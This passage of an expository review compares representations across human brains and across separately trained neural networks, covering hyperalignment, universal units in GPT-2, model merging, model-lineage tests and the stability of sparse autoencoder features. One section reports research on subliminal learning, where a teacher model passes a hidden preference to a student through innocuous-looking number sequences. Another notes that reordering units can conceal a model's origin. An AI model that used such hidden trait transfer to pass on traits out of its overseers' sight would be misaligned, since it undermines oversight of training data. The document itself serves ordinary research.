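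Measurement error may partly explain the small heritability estimate. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), which uses twins from the same project, points out that the usual model mixes error with the effects of experiences that twins do not share. Noisy measurement therefore makes a trait look less heritable than it is. If the estimates of geometry were noisier than those of layout, geometry would look less heritable even if genes affected both equally.

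A separate twin study, *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, supports the claim about layout. It links the heritability of responses at a given spot in the cortex to heritable layouts. Twins can therefore appear to process a film more similarly to each other than to a stranger, even when the stranger's brain shows the same responses slightly further along the cortex. Any comparison of the same coordinates in two people has this problem, because a difference in where they process something can look like a difference in how they process it.

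The findings on upbringing have changed. In 2025, Petre and colleagues reported that twins' shared early environment "played no role", and the other abstract from that year calls this surprising. One version of the 2026 abstract *Cortical maps diverge, representations converge along cortical hierarchy* reports only that layouts were more heritable than geometry in 394 twins. Another, apparently later, adds that geometry was "sensitive to developmental environments".

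None of the abstracts explains the change. The new analysis may have found an effect of the shared home that the old one missed. The newer phrase could also include experiences that differ between twins, in which case the two statements would not conflict. Until the reason is clear, the twin data only weakly support the idea that a common upbringing gives people a common geometry. Almost everyone in the sample may also have had the relevant experiences, such as seeing faces and using tools, and a twin study cannot detect the influence of experiences that do not vary across its sample.

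### Translation without a shared film

Hyperalignment depends on the film, which tells researchers which moment in one brain's recording corresponds to which moment in another's. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried to translate between brains without such matches, by adapting a method for translating between artificial models. They used scans of eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. They learned the translation only from photographs that no two participants had both seen.

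They first reduced the activity in each person's roughly 85,000 visual cortex voxels to 128 numbers per photograph. They trained a small program separately for each person to produce similar numbers each time that person saw the same photograph. The program used no information from other brains or from an artificial vision model.

The researchers next matched two people's photographs using only the distances among each person's own patterns. In the two-voxel example, the face and the car are 7.1 apart, and the dog is 5 from each. If B's patterns had no labels, we could still identify the dog as the point equally far from the other two, but we could not tell the face from the car, because the triangle is symmetrical. Such exact symmetries are unlikely with thousands of photographs. The researchers grouped each person's photographs into clusters, matched the clusters by the distances among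 them, and used the matches to calculate a rotation. They then improved the rotation by repeatedly pairing each point with its nearest neighbours in the other brain.

The procedure can settle on a bad match, depending on its random start, so the researchers produced ten candidate rotations for each pair of people in each direction. They chose among the candidates by checking consistency, since going from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 should give about the same result as going directly from 1 to 3. This choice also didn't require knowing which photographs matched.

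For the test, they used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. The program had to find the photograph that one person had seen among the other person's responses:

| Method | Correct first choice | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.2% | 258 |
| No alignment between people | 0.7% | 189 |
| Rotation learned without shared photographs | 78% | 2.7 |
| The same, with all eight people in one common space | 82% | 2.1 |
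| Rotation learned from shared photographs | 88% | 1.7 |

The unpaired rotation performed almost as well as one that used a dictionary. In the row without alignment, the researchers compared summary components that were calculated separately for each person and need not be in the same order, so this row does not show how well anatomical alignment could work.

A decoder trained to predict one person's voxel responses from that person's own 128 numbers could also predict them from another person's rotated numbers. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.35 on average, compared with 0.43 with the person's own numbers.

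An earlier version of the abstract called the brain representations approximately isometric, meaning that distances in one brain nearly equal those in another. The revised version drops this claim and notes that it would need a direct test. The two people's sets of distances correlated at 0.63, so the geometry was similar but far from identical. All eight programs had the same design and training goal, which may have contributed to the match. The scans were exceptionally good, with many repetitions, so the method may fail on ordinary data. It may also fail outside the visual cortex.

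A later comparison suggests that the translation is less reliable than the averages imply. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) tested the method against a newer one on the same collection of scans and averaged the results over ten random starts. When translating from participant 2 to participant 5, the original method placed 12.6% of the wrong candidates closer than the right one, while the newer method placed 6.4% closer. From participant 3 to participant 4, the original method did better, with 1.3% against 3.4%. An average rank of 2.7 among 515 photographs means that only about 0.3% of the wrong candidates were closer. Part of the gap is probably because Marcos-Manchón and colleagues selected their rotations for consistency, while averaging over all starts would include the bad ones.

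*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) applies the same kind of alignment to captions. The researchers rotate one person's brain data into another's space, then use the second person's decoder, without retraining, to describe in words the photograph the first person saw. They decode pictures, whereas Tang and Huth decoded heard language, but the two people don't need to have seen any of the same photographs.

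### Why a regular atlas can still be right

The semantic atlas from the story study shows similar areas in seven listeners, largely in the association cortex, where Petre and colleagues found the least similar layouts. Both findings can be correct because they describe different scales. The atlas treats each area of about 5 square centimetres as uniform, so it cannot show patterns within an area. Petre and colleagues mostly measured these smaller patterns, since their regions also cover only a few square centimetres each.

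*Representations of semantic relations in the human cerebral cortex* (Gallant Lab, 2026) also found regularity at the coarse scale. Participants answered questions about more than 1,000 pairs of concepts, such as whether a bicycle has a wheel. Most voxels responded best to one type of relation, and the arrangement of these preferences was consistent across participants.

Hyperalignment usually depends on such coarse regularity. Researchers first align the brains anatomically, then apply rotations within small patches, so they can match only information that already lies in roughly the same place. If one person's area for social words were at the back of the brain and another's at the front, no rotation within 20 millimetres could match them. An atlas may therefore be enough to find the area for words about family in a new listener. To tell "mother" from "sister" there, a decoder would probably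 need recordings from that listener, because the voxels that separate the two words can differ from person to person.

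## Single units in networks trained again from new random weights

Researchers can train an artificial network twice with the same design and training data and change only the seed, whereas two people's brains always differ in more than one way. When only the seed changes, a concept keeps its unit number only by chance, as the first section explained. But the second network may still contain a unit somewhere that responds to the same inputs as the original unit. This is the third level of the scale, "matching unit".

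### Four image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks from different random weights. The design was a slightly modified version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the training data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then ran the same test pictures through two of them and correlated each unit in the first with every unit in the same layer of the second. (A unit here is a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture.)

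| Layer | Units | Share with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In every layer, the best pairs were nearly perfect matches. The share of units without a match like this rose steeply after the first layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges.

Some units have no single counterpart in the other network but correspond to a small group of its units. Li and colleagues noticed that some pairs matched much less well when each unit had to have its own partner. They suggest that one network might use six units for human faces and the other five, so the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. To look for such groups, they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was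 enough in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second.

In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The error in layer 4 was 0.478, only slightly lower than the 0.488 with a penalty strong enough to suppress most of the map. Either these layers differ between the networks, or the fitting procedure failed to find the right map. The researchers could not tell which, so the experiment doesn't prove that the units in these layers have no counterpart of any kind.

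### Five versions of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching units in language models. They used two sizes of GPT-2, a design that OpenAI published in 2019, with five versions of each size that differed only in the seed. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 hidden units each, or 98,304 in total. For unit i in one model and unit j in another, they calculated the correlation

ρᵢⱼ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

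where vᵢ is the activation of unit i, μᵢ its mean and σᵢ its standard deviation over 100 million tokens, and E stands for the average over those tokens.

They then repeated the search with scrambled layers, the control from the first section. If two models shared only a subspace, a scrambled layer would match about as well as the real one. The "excess correlation" of unit i measures how much better the real units do:

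ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here M is the set of the other four models, the sum runs over them, and ρ̄ is the correlation with the scrambled coordinates. Take two invented units:

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit X, best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Unit X, best scrambled match | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Unit Y, best match | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
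| Unit Y, best scrambled match | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Unit X has an excess correlation of 0.55 and unit Y has 0.20. Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so X is universal and Y is not. Y would have passed the simpler test that Li and colleagues used. X is universal even though it has no good match in model e. This is uncommon, because a unit with a close match in one model usually has one in all four.

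About 1.3% of the units in GPT-2 medium passed (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The researchers say that no principled threshold exists, so these percentages depend on a conventional cutoff. A safer conclusion is that close counterparts are rare in all three models.

Model size alone can't explain why some models have a lower share of matching units. GPT-2 medium has a lower share than GPT-2 small, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, and its share is much lower than GPT-2 small's. Training several large models from scratch to compare them is expensive, and no count for a much larger model seems to have appeared since.

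### What the matching units respond to

The units that passed are much easier to understand than most. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found such units for 18 of the 26 letters. One unit responds when the previous token contains a comma. Others respond to plurals, negation, medical text or places in Japan.

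The researchers found units for years by looking at their outgoing weights instead. Some of these units raise the probability that the model predicts a number between 1700 and 2050, while others lower it. Oddly, units that lower the probability of a group of words are much more active when the next word belongs to that group. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these units respond when such a word is plausible but not certain, and that many imperfect units together give the model a better estimate. If so, the model has no single "year" unit that could have a counterpart in another training run.

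The matching units are inactive for most inputs and occasionally respond strongly, as expected of a unit that detects a single thing. They also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so units with large weights are probably useful.

Counterparts usually lie at a similar depth, which is the second level of the scale. Units for single words are mostly in the first two layers, and units that respond to the previous token are mostly in layers 4 to 6. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, units that raise the probability of a group of words become more common after the network's midpoint, and units that lower it become much more common at the very end. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found that the large-scale structure of attention heads' responses to different kinds of tokens was very similar across four seeds of a small language model, although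 the details differed.

Neither study retrained CLIP, so these results give only indirect evidence on whether a second training run would produce a Spider-Man unit. Like the units that recur in GPT-2, such a unit responds strongly to one subject. But it lies near the end of an image network, and few units in the later layers of the 2015 networks had a close counterpart.

### When they appear, and what removing them does

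In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed such units through training. They compared five versions of GPT-2 small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. They used 5 million tokens and applied the threshold to each pair of models instead of to the average over four.

| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
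|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the matching units are therefore already present a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the units that pass at one checkpoint still pass at a later one, and over 90% do in the last two layers. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the final share of matching units almost five times as large.

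The researchers then set the activations of all matching units to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Removing matching units from the first layer had by far the largest effect. This may be because many units there identify single words, and every later layer depends on that information.

Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other hidden units, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 small barely needs those units, even though training could have made use of them. The result comes from one small design and needs independent replication before anyone builds on it. The more modest finding, that the matching units affect the output, is easier to accept and fits with their large weights.

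### Why few matching units doesn't mean few shared concepts

It would be natural to conclude from a figure of 1% that two training runs learn almost entirely different concepts. But this would follow only if each concept had its own unit. Networks often represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a pattern over several units, and letting each unit take part in several patterns. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose that two networks with three units each represent the same four concepts:

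| Concept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| year | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| comma | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| medicine | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

Every unit responds to two concepts, and no unit in A responds to the same two as any unit in B. If the concepts occur one at a time and equally often, the highest correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is 0. The number of matching units would be zero, even though both networks distinguish all four concepts perfectly.

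This saves units but limits how many concepts can occur together. In network A, a year and a comma together produce (1, 1, 1), but so do Japan and medicine. Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are active at a time. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) draws on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that gives the conditions for recovering the features exactly. If at most k of n features are active at once, a suitable random arrangement needs on the order of k·ln(n/k) units. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, k·ln(n/k) is about 69.

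Superposition can also distort comparisons of geometry. In network A, "Japan" is closest to "year" (a distance of 1) and farthest from "medicine" (1.73). In network B, "Japan" is closest to "medicine" and farthest from "year". Over all six pairs of concepts, the two sets of distances correlate at −0.99, although the concepts are identical. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that the usual similarity scores depend on how a network mixes its features as well as on which features it has. For two networks with the same n features, mixed at random into m units, they expect a score of roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. In their simulations, two networks with identical features could score lower than two that shared only some of their features, if the first pair had fewer units.

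They also tested pairs of real image networks, including versions of CLIP, after using sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features. In most cases, the separated features predicted the other network's activations better than the raw units did. I think this is weaker evidence than the mathematics, because they trained the autoencoders jointly on both networks to find a shared code, which makes agreement more likely. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports a similar improvement in toy models and image networks.

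Two networks with few matching units could therefore still have the same concepts, or their features could differ, and counting units can't show which. Superposition may also explain why a few units match so well. Liu and colleagues point out that some prominent features may reliably get units of their own. The matching units in GPT-2 look like good candidates because they have large weights and clear meanings.

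A network can also have several units that do nearly the same thing for one concept. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 units in GPT-2 medium that respond to the beginning of a text. Such near-duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. If another network splits the same function among a different number of units, no unit in one network will exactly match a unit in the other.

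### Putting two networks' units in the same order

Researchers can reorder a network's units to match another's as closely as possible, then test the match by averaging the two networks' weights. For example, the small network from the first section has outgoing weights 3 and −2. For the input (3, 1), it and a copy with the two units swapped both give an output of 9. If we average their weights without reordering the units, each unit gets incoming weights of 1.5 and 0, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For the same input, each unit then has an activation of 4, and the output is 0.5·4 + 0.5·4 = 4. If we first swap the copy's units back, the average is the original network, and the output is 9.

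Two separate training runs never produce exact copies, so researchers measure how much the error rises between them. They gradually blend the two networks' weights, find the highest error along the way, and subtract the average error of the two original networks. Ainsworth and colleagues call this difference the loss barrier.

They matched units by their weights as well as by their activations. Matching by weights requires no data, but it is difficult because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. No known method solves the whole problem efficiently. They therefore improved the order of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeated this until nothing changed, which took seconds to a few minutes.

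Reordering removed the barrier between two separately trained ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. On the much larger ImageNet, reordering shrank the barrier but did not remove it. The researchers also constructed networks for which no reordering works, so success depends on the kind of solution ordinary training finds.

A merger may succeed because the networks are wide, rather than because most of their units have counterparts. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that earlier mergers needed very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 with 32 times its normal width. It shows that widening the networks can be enough without reordering their units, provided one rescales the merged network's outputs. The merged network then behaves much like the two originals with their outputs combined. Reordering does help in narrower networks, but the disappearance of the barrier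 doesn't prove that each unit has a true counterpart, because the algorithm gives every unit a partner, however poor the match.

Reordering units is not the only way to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also rotates the residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary, and reports that separately trained image transformers merge much better than with reordering alone. The method can also align two models of different widths, whose units can't all be matched one to one.

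### Copies that keep their layout

Developers make many models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further instead of starting from new random weights. The units of a fine-tuned model can keep the positions they had in the original, as mentioned in the first section.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to detect whether one model descends from another. They match the units of two models by the similarity of their weights or activations, then check whether unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. They score the agreement between the two orders with a rank correlation:

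r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner lies from the unit's own position. If units 1 to 5 match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, then r = 1 − 6·(1 + 1)/(5·24) = 0.9. For two independent models, every order of partners is equally likely, so r should be close to 0 in a large layer.

They tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test detected the relationship even for Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. With thousands of units, a test can detect a fairly weak tendency, so this result alone doesn't show how many units kept their place. But it does show that when one artificial network descends from another, units can keep the "same address" far beyond what chance would explain.

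The test fails if someone deliberately reorders the units after fine-tuning, since this hides the common origin without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that aligns the units first. It also works between models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

A unit that keeps its number may still change what it responds to. Anyone using a map of the original model on a fine-tuned copy therefore has to check the units again, but the map can suggest which ones to check first.

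### A preference passed on through numbers

Models with a common origin can also pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. The student sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers contain no reference to cats.

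Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights. They offered a mathematical explanation for why a shared start would help. The change in weights that makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly alters the numbers the teacher generates. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar direction, and so acquires the preference too. A student that starts from different weights must change them differently to imitate the numbers, and that change may have nothing to do with cats.

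*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the teacher and student need a shared starting point, because the student must have the same internal links between preferences and numbers as the teacher. An experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) seemed to support this. When an OLMo model taught a Qwen model, the student named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after. When the roles were swapped, the share went from 1.5% to 1.7%.

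Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer without a shared start. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what teacher and student had in common. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical (median) rise among those students, in percentage points:

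| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share | Pythia: rise | OLMo: share | OLMo: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(For Pythia, "data" means the order of the same texts, and for OLMo it means the choice of texts.)

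The transfer is much stronger when teacher and student come from the same trained model. Sharing only the random starting weights helps far less, and in OLMo not at all. In a second experiment, students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, and those from the same trained model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. A shared start helps in some settings but isn't necessary for transfer.

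It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on matching units. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, which removed any order or pattern. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. The frequency of certain numbers can evidently transmit part of the preference, and two models could link those numbers to an animal even if the link is in different units in each model.

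Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to start from different weights had started from the same ones, so the team had to train replacements. Anyone who compares units across seeds should check for this, because a shared start could make separate training runs look more alike than they are.

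## Features found by retrained sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to recover concepts the model represents in superposition, as patterns over several units. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called the dictionary. If two networks differ only in how they combine units to represent the same concepts, their SAEs should find the same features even where their units don't match.

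### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

Here h is the list of activations in one layer for one token. The encoder turns it into the code z, which gives each feature in the dictionary a strength of zero or more. The decoder then adds up the features in proportion to their strengths to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1, and e and d are biases. Training minimises

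L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R(z) penalizes codes that use many features or strong ones. A useful code needs both terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the error term stops the encoder from producing sparse codes that lose the original activation. In the classic design, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

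Suppose that a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, "year" (1, 0), "comma" (0, 1) and "Japan" (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activation by each feature's direction, and the SAE keeps only the strongest feature for each token. For the activation (3, 4), the strengths are 3 for "year", 4 for "comma" and 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5 for "Japan". The SAE keeps "Japan", and the decoder returns 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation. Adding 3 of "year" to 4 of "comma" would also give (3, 4), but sparsity favors "Japan" because it uses one feature instead of two and has a classic penalty of 5 instead of 7.

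If Japan and a year occur together, the activation might be (5, 4), which is 5 times "Japan" plus 2 times "year". This SAE would keep only "Japan", with a strength of 6.2, and return (3.72, 4.96) instead of (5, 4). Real SAEs therefore keep more features per token and have far larger dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16,384 features for activations of 768 numbers, with 64 active at a time.

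### Why researchers expected features to recur

A 2023 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research, argued that several SAE features in a small language model each have a specific function and don't correspond to single units. It also listed universality as a property of the features.

There was also a mathematical reason for optimism. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if data are sums of a few items from a dictionary, enough samples can determine that dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its items. But the paper leaves open when a learning algorithm is guaranteed to find it. A language model's activations may also fail to meet the proof's conditions. For example, if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably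 separate them.

The order of features in the dictionary is arbitrary, so a feature's number, like a unit's, has no meaning. Researchers have to match features by their directions or by the inputs that activate them.

Researchers can test whether features recur by retraining only the sparse autoencoder (SAE), or by retraining the model as well. If they retrain only the SAE, the model's activations stay the same, so any difference in the features must come from the SAE. If they also retrain the model, a difference can come from either. A low overlap between the features found in two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the features overlap when two SAEs are trained on the same model.

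### A new SAE for the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the SAE's seed between runs. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

To compare two SAEs, they paired the features one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This is far closer than chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

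The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was 30%. The similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, so most of the unshared features were not close to matching.

Additional SAEs recovered only some of the missing features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were rare, but some had a clear meaning. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description was 86.5% accurate at telling which texts activated the feature, compared with 50% by chance. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. Both SAEs had a feature for adverbs such as "often", and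 these two features had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can end.

### The type of SAE matters

The 30% figure depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows or as more features are active at once, and that it is higher for classic ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap using ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

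Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the SAE type on GPT-2 more closely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

where Xᵢ is the number of other SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i. A feature that reappears in 38 SAEs has p̂ = 0.4. They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75, so a typical pair of these SAEs had far more features in common than those of Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues used another model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only the decoder's directions.

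The table shows results for several types of SAE with 16,384 features. "Variation explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
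| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With a similar number of active features, the ReLU SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. With 91 active features per token, the ReLU SAE reconstructs them almost as well as the TopK SAE does with 32, and it is still more stable.

This order may not hold outside language models. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the reverse for DINOv2, an image model. With about 30 active features, TopK SAEs had a consistency score of 0.90 across seeds, and ReLU SAEs had 0.79.

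The effect of dictionary size also varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's statement that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale is therefore too general.

### What is lost with the unstable features

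A feature that appears in only one SAE could be important to the model but easy to miss, or it could hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features from the SAE's code and replacing GPT-2's original activations with the resulting reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

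Part of this difference may arise because stable features more often reach high values when they are active. Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can miss many unstable features without losing much of the information GPT-2 uses for its predictions. The researchers measured the average effect of removing randomly chosen features, so a particular unstable feature could still matter for a rare but important kind of text.

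Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of descriptions of stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and one stable feature responds to "no longer" and similar negations.

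The stable features seem to reflect something GPT-2 has learned, because few features were stable when the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features of this random model still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that another SAE would find the same feature. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes stability across seeds as a practical filter. This filter would remove many accidental features, but also interpretable ones like the feature for country names in court citations.

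### How a subspace can recur without its axes

When a feature fails to reappear, the information it carried may still be in the other SAE, spread over several features. Suppose that one SAE has the three features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

- (⅔, ⅔, −⅓)
- (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)
- (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

Each of these has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. The cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is either ⅔ or −⅓, so no pair reaches 0.7 and the overlap is zero. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. For the activation (5, 5, 2), the strengths are 5, 5 and 2 in the first SAE and 6, 3 and 3 in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, using three features whose strengths add up to 12, so neither the error nor the penalty favours one set during training.

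The two SAEs may not do equally well on other activations. The first needs only one feature for (5, 0, 0), while the second would need a negative strength, which SAEs don't allow. The axes remain ambiguous only if the properties rarely occur alone, or if representing those cases well barely lowers the SAE's training loss.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that a TopK SAE can have this problem even when the activations vary along a single line. Two features that lean away from the line in opposite directions can add up to a point on it, because their sideways parts cancel. If each leans by 60 degrees, an activation of length 4 on the line is 4 times one feature plus 4 times the other. A second SAE can use a pair that leans in a different dimension. Both SAEs reconstruct the line perfectly, but each feature in one pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with each feature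 in the other.

A single feature along the line would do the same job with a strength of 4. The classic penalty favours this solution because 4 is less than 4 + 4, but a TopK SAE that is allowed two features gains nothing from using only one. This may help explain why TopK SAEs of language models are less stable than ReLU SAEs, and why they become less stable as k rises.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such ambiguity in GPT-2. The unstable features of an SAE spread over fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Their effective dimension was 59–65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE also account well for the unstable features in another. But unrelated subspaces of this size would overlap too. A subspace with 450 of 768 dimensions contains on average 450/768 ≈ 59% of the squared length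 of a random vector, so only overlap beyond that is informative. In a second test, which is less affected by this problem, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in generic directions in a space of 32 dimensions, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs still found similar planes. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

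On the scale from the first section, a stable feature has its own counterpart, much like a matching unit, while the unstable features at best share a subspace. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion therefore still holds for the full dictionary. But not all of an SAE's features are arbitrary, since about half of those in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared almost every time the SAE was retrained.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

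SAEs that reconstruct activations well may still be far from the features they would find with more training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic with remainders after division by 113. The reconstruction error settled within 20 passes through the data, but at that stage two SAEs with different seeds were no more alike than two random dictionaries.

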